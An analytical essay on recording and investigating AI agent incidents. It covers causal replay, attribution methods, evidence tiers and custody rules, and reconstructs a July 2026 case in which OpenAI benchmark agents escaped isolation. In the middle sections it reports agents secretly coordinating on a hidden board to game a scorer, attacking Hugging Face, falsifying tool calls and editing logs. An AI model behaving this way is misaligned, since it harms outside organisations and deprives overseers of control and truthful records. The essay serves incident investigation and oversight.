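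Comparing replays only with each other can miss an error they all share, so they need to be compared with the original run. Comparing final results wouldn't have revealed the problem either. The script kept retrying failed tools until they worked, so the task's final grade was the same every time.

Replay is hardest when a corrected action would have drawn a different response from the outside world. The recorder has the database's result for the faulty query but not for the corrected one, which the agent never ran. The investigator can run the corrected query on a backup from before the deletion. Without a backup, she has to make up a result, and the outcome of the replay then depends partly on what she made up. If the next step had been an email to a customer, no backup could supply the customer's reply.

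Editing only the agent's history can make it inconsistent with the state of the world. If an investigator removes the reset from the history but leaves the tables empty, the agent finds damage with no recorded cause. Its behaviour is then weak evidence of what it would have done if the reset had never happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend starting from a point before the error, or changing the history and the world together.

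### Two agents and one deleted table

Replay is harder to interpret when several agents could have done the same damage. Sardianos and colleagues designed HANSARD's method of analysis for this problem, especially for "attribution laundering", in which an act is spread over interchangeable agents so that removing any one of them would not change the outcome.

Suppose a company has two maintenance agents, A and B, and a customer table disappears. In the first case, A deletes the table, but B would have deleted it if A hadn't. In the second, both agents send a delete command, and either command alone would have deleted the table.

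HANSARD measures the effect of a group of agents by removing it from the replay and letting everyone else react:

*v*(group) = probability of harm in the unchanged replay − probability of harm without the group

In the first case, removing only A has no effect because B deletes the table instead, and removing only B has no effect because A still deletes it. Removing both saves the table. So *v*(A) = 0, *v*(B) = 0 and *v*(A and B) = 1. The second case gives the same three values because either agent's command is enough on its own to delete the table.

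The synergy residual compares the harm that removing everyone would avert with the harm that removing agents one at a time would avert:

*ρ* = [*v*(A and B) − *v*(A) − *v*(B)] / *v*(A and B) = (1 − 0 − 0) / 1 = 1

A value near 1 means that no single agent was decisive and the harm came from the agents' combined actions. An operator therefore can't point to the zeros and claim that nobody's agent mattered.

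The Shapley shares are also the same in both cases. Whichever agent joins first adds 0 and the other adds 1, so each agent's average is one half. In the first case, this assigns B half the harm from a deletion it never carried out.

To tell the cases apart, HANSARD holds some agents to their recorded behaviour, which it calls pinning. In the first case, B's recorded behaviour was to do nothing. If the investigator pins B to that and removes A, the table survives, so A was a cause. B wasn't, because it took no action. In the second case, B's recorded behaviour was to delete the table. If the investigator pins B to that and removes A, the table is still deleted. The same happens if the investigator pins A and removes B, so neither agent alone qualifies as a cause.

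The table adds a third case for contrast, in which A asks B to delete the table and B does so. Neither would have acted without the other.

| | B stood by | Both deleted | A asked, B deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Synergy residual | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley share of each agent | ½ | ½ | ½ |
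| Cause | A | Neither alone, but the pair together | A and B, each alone |

These answers agree with Joseph Halpern's 2015 definition of causation, which Sardianos and colleagues adopt. It allows an investigator to hold other events fixed, but only as they actually happened. She may hold B fixed as doing nothing in the first case, because B did nothing, but not in the second, where B sent the command. The definition also allows a set of events to be a cause if no smaller part of it would do, which is why the pair qualifies in the second case.

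Pinning identifies the agent that did the damage, though it can seem artificial because B would not in fact have stood by while the table survived. Plain removal shows whether stopping that agent would have prevented the damage. In the first case, A destroyed the table, but switching off A would not have saved it. The company needs the first fact to explain the incident and the second to prevent another.

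With real agents, the effects would be estimates from repeated replays. HANSARD counts something as a cause only if the lower end of the 95% interval for its effect exceeds a set threshold. The investigator has to state that threshold and how many agents she tried pinning at once. If she finds nothing, she may report that she found no cause within that limit, but she may not clear anyone.

Nobody has calibrated the synergy residual on real incidents, and Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how it behaves when some agents are interchangeable and others depend on one another. Innocent designs can also score 1, since companies often run spare agents so that one can take over from another. A high residual shows that another agent could have caused the harm if the first had not, but it is not evidence that anyone intended to use that redundancy to avoid blame.

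### What each tier of evidence permits

HANSARD limits what an investigator may claim according to the evidence she has. Each tier except E0 includes everything in the tier before it.

| Tier | Evidence | What she may claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible account based on reading the trace | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed trace from one witness, with proofs of integrity and completeness | What the record contains, and advice on repairs |
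| E2 | Replays that test the cause, with the interval and the limits of the search | That something caused the harm |
| E3 | Confirmation by independent witnesses under separate control | That a named person or organisation was behind it |

For the deleted database, an investigator at E1 could report that the agent ran the reset script and advise the company to use separate databases. She would need the replays with the corrected query to say that the faulty query caused the deletion, and records from a source such as the hosting company to name the party behind it. The public accounts of the Replit incident would reach only E0.

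An operator's preparation limits the level a finding can reach. Without sealed recording, no finding can exceed E0. An operator whose readiness profile provides for replay can reach E2. E3 also requires standing agreements with other organisations to publish hashes of their logs. Sardianos and colleagues expect most investigations to end at E1, and warn that using E1 evidence to support an accusation would produce confident mistakes.

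That warning is sound, but the lowest limit seems too strict. Suppose an operator has only an ordinary, unsealed log, and the hosting company's independent log shows the same five tables dropped at the same time. HANSARD would classify the finding as only a hypothesis because nobody prepared for it. Most people would consider two matching records from separate companies good evidence that the tables were dropped, and courts routinely weigh evidence that nobody sealed. The tiers work better for limiting what investigators claim in their own reports than for deciding what others may believe.

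### Why a cause is not yet a responsible party

A replay can show that the deletion wouldn't have happened if the database account had lacked permission to drop tables, but not whose job it was to remove that permission. The developer who started the run, the administrator who created the account and the company that sold the agent might each say it was someone else's, and the answer may be in a contract that the recorder didn't capture.

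HANSARD reports the two separately for this reason. After identifying causes and dividing the harm between agents, it traces the chain from each agent to the people or organisations it acted for. It then considers whether each of those people or organisations could have foreseen the harm and had the power to intervene. An agent can't pay damages, so the inquiry has to end with a person or an organisation.

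The numerical shares are a poor guide to blame. Sardianos and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Saxena and colleagues in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgments. A possible reason appears in the table of two agents, where the Shapley value gives each agent one half whether it stood by, acted in parallel or carried out a request. Few people would judge those three cases the same. A company that used such shares to split a compensation bill would be blaming the agents' owners on the basis of numbers that only describe how the agents interacted.

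Investigators may also stop looking for causes too early. Ezell and colleagues borrow from the study of human error in aviation and medicine, which treats an accident as the result of a chain of events. They distinguish an agent's own errors, such as misunderstanding a request, from the circumstances it worked in and the choices made in its design and training. The agent's error is closest to the harm, but the circumstances and earlier choices make that error possible. In the database example, the faulty query was the agent's error, the wrong label was a circumstance, and the decision to trust that label was part of the guardrail's design. For each of these causes, a different person could have prevented the deletion.

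*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly notes that tools that look only for an agent at fault can miss the cause, because it sometimes lies elsewhere. It recommends that software rank likely steps and find similar incidents, and that a human reviewer accept the proposal, revise it or decline to decide. The file should keep the software's proposal separate from the finding the reviewer signs, so a later reader can see where they differ.

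## What the records showed in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents cybersecurity tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym, intending each agent to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to use an internal server as an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, and much of the discussion was about how to get a passing score anyway. On 11 July about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find information about the automatic scorer. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

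Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the incident from OpenAI's records during six days at the company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests the abilities and behaviour of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their investigation, reported on 26 August, was a good test of how useful agent records are, because the records had ordinary gaps and the agents had tried to alter some of the records.

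### The board and the transcripts

OpenAI copied the relevant part of the server on 20 July. The copy contained about 20 million files and directories, of which about 1.2 million began with a prefix that agents used for their messages. Most of these were fragments, because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After reassembly, there were about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. With an OpenAI researcher's help, the investigators also examined the remaining 18.8 million entries. They concluded that these weren't intentional communication, but a sample suggested that over 90% related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks.

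The other main source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

The investigators needed both sources because the board's messages were terse and anyone could post under any name. At first they weren't sure that one name always meant one agent, and they took "PHASEONE" for a phase of a project when it was part of an agent's name. They resolved both questions by tracing messages back to transcripts. On 13 July, after one agent mistakenly posted under another's name, 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically. They signed only 429 messages that day, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

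The chains of thought suggested that the agents' main motive was more often interest in the scorer than in solutions or other agents' runs. From the actions alone, an investigator might have concluded that the agents wanted to steal answers. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs. When asked for each agent's primary motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other runs for about 30%. These percentages are rough because the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully and found the two motives hard to separate.

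The reasoning text also contained a mistake that a log of actions would not have explained. Agents wrote that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI's version of the test included no such check. A search of the transcripts found no agent planning to falsify its chain of thought, and OpenAI says it tries to avoid training on chains of thought. Both are reasons to give the reasoning some weight here, since training pressure can teach a model to hide its plans.

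### How a broader search changed the findings

The investigators received their evidence in stages, and what they could conclude depended on how OpenAI had selected it.

| Visit | Transcripts | Board entries | State of the findings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then about 1.2 million late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | About 1.2 million | Basic kinds of message and coordination mapped, but great uncertainty about how sophisticated the coordination was |
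| 15–16 August | 1,196 from a broader search, about 1,300 in all | About 1.2 million | Joint projects in order, about 700 participants in the attack, falsified tool calls |

OpenAI found the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. It found the 1,196 that it supplied in mid-August with a simpler, broader search for any ExploitGym run between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the board's location. The two sets together contained about 1,300 different transcripts, so roughly 180 must have been in both. The second search therefore missed about 100 transcripts that the first had found.

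During the second visit, the investigators measured how much the first set of transcripts covered. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, found 15 about the attack, and could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI later traced six of the same 15. Three matches out of 15 are compatible with a true share anywhere from 4% to 48%. OpenAI then narrowed a larger sample of 2,000 messages to about 300 that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for missed matches, it put the share at roughly 30%. The set had been chosen for signs of intrusion, yet it lacked the transcripts behind most messages about the intrusion.

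The larger set of records let the investigators see which agent had written a message, which agents had read it and what they did next, so they could follow work assignments between agents and put the joint projects in order. They also learned that the attack had grown out of projects to fool the scorer. Searching for signs of intrusion is a poor way to find such projects, because many of the agents working on them hadn't yet touched Hugging Face. An earlier search for deception had also missed the falsified tool calls, which were discovered only in mid-August.

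Some findings rest on small samples because the investigators didn't repeat every early analysis on the full set of transcripts. For example, their finding that agents often wrote that their behaviour was outside the task came from scans of 10 to 30 transcripts.

### Defects in the records

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said that it couldn't reconstruct them within its limits on time and computing. The investigators therefore looked for tool results that included the current time, which agents often saw only because they had internet access that OpenAI hadn't intended. The investigators estimated the times in between by assuming that every step took equally long. When they tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates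 were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours.

Those figures overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the test left out the stretches at either end of a transcript. OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. That accuracy is enough for an hourly chart of the attack but not for deciding which of two agents acted first. The retrieval also suggests that at least some of the exact times existed in OpenAI's systems and were missing only from the transcripts it handed over.

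Most transcripts were also missing small parts. When the platform reset an agent's container, it returned the agent to an earlier state and removed the latest activity from the transcript, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. One agent later wrote in its chain of thought that it saw messages it had apparently posted but didn't remember. The investigators estimate that resets removed the record of 3% to 4% of what these agents did after they found the board.

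An unknown fraction of transcripts ended early. In three cases, the board contained messages from an agent dated between 30 minutes and about three and a half hours after its transcript stopped. A script that the agent had left running wrote one of these messages, so that agent may have finished when its transcript stopped. The transcripts also lack a proper ending, which makes it hard to explain why many agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at once at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed them, but they don't know which one or why.

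The largest loss of records came before the attack. Agents were using an earlier board on the same server by 26 June, when one of them gained administrator access. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the server with a fresh one, which erased the board. It allowed experiments to restart on 7 July, and agents were communicating again by the next day. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the replacement. OpenAI attested that the investigators were missing no critical steps, but they had no copy of the old board to check this against.

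Even the surviving board may have been altered. OpenAI says agents had administrator permissions on the machines running the server by 19 July, a day before OpenAI made the copy. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but saw none succeed. They think it unlikely that anyone materially altered the board, but they had no transcripts from the days after 13 July. OpenAI estimates that the board contained at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that went through the server, and agents also exchanged some files elsewhere.

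About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified. The investigators judged these falsifications to be small tests. They looked for more serious falsification and found none, but acknowledged that a successful attempt might leave no trace in a transcript.

Agents had access to some logs of their own actions, and many of the agents edited them. Greenblatt notes that the transcripts came from a different source, so these edits did not affect the evidence.

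### Tracing 100 messages

With the larger set, the investigators repeated their completeness check. They again drew 100 messages at random, leaving out file fragments, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that wrote each one. The appendix gives these results:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript had already ended | 3 |
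| Found the agent, but a reset had removed that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent that probably wrote a script that sent the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

These rows add up to 101. According to the text, the search found the action for 93 messages and only the agent for six more, which leaves one unexplained. The investigators may have counted one message twice. A script wrote one of the three messages that appeared after a transcript had ended, so that message would also fit the row for scripts.

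Taking the text's figures, the transcripts included the author of 99 of the 100 messages. The lower end of an exact 95% interval is the share *p* at which a result this good would have a probability of only 2.5%:

100*p*<sup>99</sup>(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>100</sup> = 0.025

This gives a lower end of *p* = 94.6%, and the upper end is just under 100%. For the 93 messages whose exact action turned up, the interval is 86.1% to 97.1%. If the error in the table changes either count by one, the lower ends move by less than two percentage points.

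Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set wrote "well over 95%" of the relevant messages and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. The first claim is slightly stronger than this sample alone can support. The second fits both the sample and their separate estimate of what the resets removed.

The check is convincing because it compares two records from different systems. But it measures the share of messages, so a few agents that posted often count for more than many that posted rarely. It can't detect agents that read the board without posting or that communicated only through another channel. The intervals are also valid only if the AI agent matched messages correctly, and the earlier disagreement over whether there were three or six matches out of 15 shows that such searches can miss many matches.

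### AI analysts reading AI transcripts

There was too much evidence for anyone to read in the time available. If each of the 1,300 transcripts had only a million tokens, or very roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed teams of further agents and produced well over a thousand pages. OpenAI provided the API credits (prepaid use of its models), and the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth, or about $300 per transcript, although this total also covers analysis of the board.

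The investigators ran 12 searches over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as warning a human or communicating outside the board. For every passage, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance. Other agents summarised the results, and the investigators read selected passages themselves.

Several errors went unnoticed for some time. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for agents that considered warning a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were real. The search for falsified tool calls missed several, including some by the agent that had founded the main board.

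The analysts also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they read about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

Another reason to doubt GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis is that the model was one of those involved in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis, but they aren't confident they would have caught any.

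These weaknesses affect some findings much more than others. The claim that agents coordinated an attack is reliable because a person can read the passages an analyst cites. Claims that something was rare or never happened depend on how much the search missed. Examples are the report's findings that no agent in the transcripts tried to alert a human and that agents seldom reasoned about deceiving people. Counts also depend on definitions. The share of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts was at least 20% under strict criteria, but about 50% under looser criteria that included some other kinds of tampering.

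Investigators could measure how often the search misses examples by planting known ones in copies of the transcripts and counting how many it finds. They could also repeat the most important searches with another developer's model, which would reduce the worry that a model might be lenient towards copies of itself. The operator would have to agree to let that model read its transcripts.

### OpenAI's report and later findings

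OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. It is 37 pages long, compared with 91 for the investigators' report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but it covers more ground, including security failures and planned fixes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop adds that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the incident, and that OpenAI called it a failure of alignment as much as of security.

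The two reports agree on the main events. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also attributes the incident primarily to an internal research model and describes unauthorised communication between models. OpenAI supplied the investigators' data and drew on their work for its own report, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims. Readers have to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of the behaviour in May and of the compromise of its own systems after 13 July.

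Hugging Face's records provide a better check on when the attack ended. The company reports that it cut off access on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access at that time, so the accounts of two organisations with different interests agree.

OpenAI also says its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. The investigators didn't assess this claim, but they think the cybersecurity filters, which OpenAI had switched off for these tests, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Someone with the transcripts could test OpenAI's claim by running the same guardrails on them.

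Records are of little use until someone reads them. OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July, ten days after hundreds of its agents had written about the attack in their chains of thought. It now plans more monitoring of that text. OpenAI later found the Medicare breach, which took place about a week before the period that the outside investigators examined.

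### What better recording would have changed

A different recording practice could have prevented or reduced each defect. Sealing the records would at best have made some of the defects visible, rather than prevented any.

| Defect | Practice that would have helped | What a seal would have done |
|---|---|---|
| No times for individual actions | Record the time of every event and include it in the export | Nothing |
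| Parts lost in resets | Send each event at once to storage that a reset doesn't affect | Exposed the loss, if someone outside held a later hash |
| Transcripts that ended early | Write a final event that gives the reason for stopping | Exposed a missing ending, if someone outside held a later hash |
| Earlier board erased on 6 July | Copy the server before replacing it | Nothing, since a hash can't restore a message |
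| Falsified tool calls | Record what actually ran from a place the agent can't reach | Nothing, since the recorder would have sealed the false version |
| Possible edits to the later board | Copy the board regularly to separate storage | Exposed edits to entries already sealed |
| Messages on other channels | Send all outside traffic through one monitored exit | Nothing |

The easiest improvements would have been to record times and final events, which add only a few bytes each. Copying the server before replacing it would have taken more effort during a security investigation, but it would have preserved the only full record of how agents communicated before July. Recording what actually ran is harder, because the agents had escaped their containers and a monitor on the same machine might not have been safe either.

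Better logs alone wouldn't have let the investigators test causes by replay, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal research model after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The explanation of the attack therefore rests on what the agents did and wrote. OpenAI could permit a replay later if it keeps the model, but a faithful replay would also need the exact state of the board and of every active agent at a single moment, which transcripts with gaps and estimated times can't provide.

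Removing one agent from such a replay, even the one that founded the main board, might reveal little. Others had already been using a different board for about five hours, and the agents might well have gathered there instead. A more useful test might keep all the agents and replace the impossible tasks with solvable ones. Wijk and colleagues report that an estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets can't be exploited in the intended way, and think this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. If the agents still built a board and attacked an outside company when every task had a solution, removing the impossible tasks would not be enough to prevent a repeat.

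## Who should hold and open the recorder

OpenAI decided which transcripts the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack received, and which dates those transcripts covered. After a crash, an airline cannot choose which flight recorder data investigators receive. Flight recorders for agents have so far adopted few of the rules that make aircraft recorders credible.

### Who controls an aircraft's recorders

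An airliner carries one recorder for flight data, such as speed and control positions, and another for sound in the cockpit. Specialist manufacturers build them to standards that aviation regulators set. After an accident, the airline has to preserve both and hand them to a public investigator. In the United States, this is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which reads them in its own laboratory.

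Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), sets the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. Its investigators must be independent and have unhampered access to the evidence, including the recorders. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft, and the airline's home country, can send representatives. The only purpose of the investigation is to prevent further accidents, and courts and police deal with blame separately.

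Cockpit recordings have extra protection because they capture people talking at work, and pilots might speak less freely if anyone could use their words against them. Annex 13 allows an authority to release a recording for a purpose other than accident investigation, such as a prosecution, only if the benefit outweighs the likely harm to current and future investigations. US law forbids the NTSB to publish cockpit audio, but the board publishes a transcript of the relevant parts. A judge can give the parties to a lawsuit limited access to the recording. In a claim for damages, the parties can use the factual reports by the board's investigators as evidence, but not the board's conclusions about the cause.

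In an NTSB investigation, the airline and the manufacturers supply engineers who know the aircraft. They can't send lawyers or insurers, and the NTSB decides what to publish.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An agent's operator often builds the recorder, holds the keys and chooses what to release. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes Justin Boitano, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, calling the harness "the flight recorder" because it can see everything the agent does. But the operator runs the harness, so if it serves as the recorder, investigators get their evidence from the company they are investigating. A harness can also drop events or record false ones.

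An agent's failure is also easier to hide than a crash, because it may leave traces that only the operator can recognise. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own logs nearly eight weeks after it happened, and the Australian agency did not know about the breach until OpenAI told it. During that time, even an authority with full power to open OpenAI's records would have had no reason to do so. A power to demand records therefore needs to be paired with a duty to report incidents.

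The people who need protection also differ, because an agent's record covers the customers whose messages the agent read and the employees who approved its actions. The agent's reasoning text raises no comparable privacy concern of its own, but it may reveal how a company trained its model.

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal states. They considered it critical for discovering why a robot caused an accident, and doubted that the public would trust robots without it. Investigators can seize a robot after an accident, as they can an aircraft, but a hosted agent may use a model they cannot obtain and run for ten minutes in a container that the platform then deletes.

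### Five ways to arrange custody and access

| Arrangement | Who can withhold records | Who can publish | What happens to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator keeps everything | The operator | The operator | They stay in the company |
| A third party holds a copy in escrow | Nobody alone, if three parties hold shares of the key and any two can open it | Whoever the escrow agreement names | The custodian stores them encrypted |
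| The operator invites investigators | The operator | The investigators, within the agreed terms | The operator can redact them |
| Companies report to a confidential exchange | Each member, since it writes its own report | The exchange publishes general lessons, and members publish their own accounts | The exchange keeps the reports confidential |
| A public body demands records | Nobody, apart from legal exceptions | The public body | Officials hold them under confidentiality rules |

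Letting the operator keep the recorder costs the least and is good enough for failures that harm nobody else. An outside anchor prevents the operator from secretly altering the record, but the operator can still refuse to show it to anyone.

Escrow can remove that veto. Suppose the operator encrypts each run and divides the key into three shares, one for itself, one for the custodian and one for a representative of its customers. Any two shares open the record. A scheme Adi Shamir published in 1979 does this with a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key. Each share is another point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the key, but lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere, so one share reveals nothing about the key.

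For example, a key of 7 can be split using the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, keeping only the remainder after dividing each *y* by 11. The shares are (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5), and any two of them are enough to recover the key. Real keys are far larger numbers.

The custodian and the customers' representative could then open the record over the operator's objection, but neither alone could read customers' messages. This arrangement doesn't stop the operator from sending the custodian an incomplete copy. It also depends on a contract, which a customer whose database an agent deleted might have, but a stranger whose systems it attacked probably doesn't.

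### The terms of the July 2026 investigation

The inquiry at OpenAI shows what access investigators can get by invitation. Wijk and colleagues reached an agreement with the company on 29 July. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, as OpenAI invited them back twice because of gaps in the data. They took no payment, although OpenAI supplied the credits for their analysis. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

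OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of actions, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, collaboration between agents and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour.

The agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many of them accepted assignments from agents they had never encountered. The investigators couldn't pursue this because it was out of scope.

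OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. In one place, it removed details of how it had trained and used the internal research model, because it considered them intellectual property. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators made corrections and changed the emphasis and tone.

The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Such a statement is useful because it lets investigators who have promised to keep a secret warn readers when something important is missing, but they can only warn about information they have seen.

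METR had already described what a thorough investigation needs, shortly after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the kinds of access METR wanted, and the table compares them with what the July investigators got.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model |
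| Complete transcripts, or environments in which to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, many with parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, since the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data, for a still deeper inquiry | Nothing |

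METR also thought investigators should assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address the root causes. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. By that standard, the work at OpenAI was a good initial inquiry but not a root-cause investigation.

Critics thought the team was too small and the scope too narrow, given that the agents had also compromised OpenAI's own systems. They also objected that the investigators had to analyse the evidence with a model involved in the attack. Some said nobody should call the inquiry independent, because a company that can redact the report, refuse the next visit and withdraw free credits has power over the investigators even if it never uses that power. One remedy they suggested was a law giving investigators the kind of access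 the NTSB has.

The argument for accepting such terms is that nobody could compel OpenAI to agree to anything. A company that faces harsh demands, or gets only criticism for opening its records, may refuse next time, leaving the public with only the company's own report. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent and note that OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

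The critics' objection to the scope seems stronger than their objection to the redactions. The published report describes falsified tool calls and hundreds of agents knowingly attacking another company, so OpenAI evidently didn't use its right to redact to remove everything embarrassing. But the agreement kept the investigators from studying OpenAI's safeguards or its training, so there were no findings about them to redact. The risk of deterring companies from granting access is a reason to accept limited access while it is voluntary, but not a reason to keep it voluntary.

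### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026, a group of companies proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential exchange for incident reports, in a draft introduced by the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The draft's contributors include Nvidia, Hugging Face, Red Hat, CrowdStrike and Cisco, and belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition for sharing AI security tools. SAFE would collect reports of incidents and near misses, look for safeguards that fail repeatedly, and publish recommendations, possibly with reusable tests and detection rules. No single vendor would control its findings, and it would not assign blame or enforce rules.

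Members would report any case in which an AI system enters another organisation's systems without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation. Under the draft, as quoted by Axios, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so members would have to report an event even if the agent believed it was in a simulation.

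The draft also asks members to preserve prompts, agent traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. Members should still leave out the passwords themselves.

The Linux Foundation gives no deadlines in its announcement, but Axios and Cybersecurity Dive report them from the draft.

| Deadline | What the member has to do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
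| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential initial report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

OpenAI emailed the Australian agency about the Medicare breach 29 days after documenting it. Under SAFE, the company would have been expected to submit a confidential report within four business days and notify the agency as soon as possible.

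SAFE's weakness is its lack of legal protection. Axios reports that it has no formal safe harbour for companies that volunteer damaging details. A TinyFish newsletter quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that someone suing a member could demand the records it had preserved for SAFE. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, warns that information sharing quickly loses value if participants fear penalties, liability or losing out to competitors. Its members would benefit from legal protection, but the warning is still plausible.

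The organisers say they modelled SAFE on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which works quite differently from accident investigation. Pilots and air traffic controllers are the main contributors, and they send in written accounts of unsafe events that usually did no harm. NASA has no power to punish contributors, and it removes identifying details before adding a report to its database. The aviation regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person responsible reports them promptly. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

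That exclusion suggests that the objection about lawsuits is weaker when a lawsuit is already likely. A company whose agent has broken into another company's systems should expect to be sued and must preserve the relevant records anyway, so SAFE adds little risk. The objection is much stronger for near misses. If an agent almost deletes a customer's database and nobody outside notices, a written report creates evidence that might otherwise never have existed. Only the operator can report near misses, so legal protection would help most in those cases.

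Several of the most important companies haven't joined. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (October 2026) reported that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were still not among the alliance's more than 100 members. Asked about OpenAI, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford said hundreds of companies were waiting for approval, which doesn't show whether OpenAI had applied. He also acknowledged that companies would ask whether sharing was in their own interest. Victims could supply some of the missing information. Hugging Face, for example, is a member and could report an attack by a non-member's agents.

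A pilot's response to the proposal, published by CircleID, argues that whoever builds the exchange will eventually define what counts as an incident, and urges United Nations bodies to ask for access to the lessons SAFE collects. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists SAFE as its current request for comments.

### What authorities can demand

The EU's AI Act grants the broadest powers. Once the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, national authorities will be able to require providers to hand over those systems' logs. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand information from them, evaluate their models and fine those that refuse.

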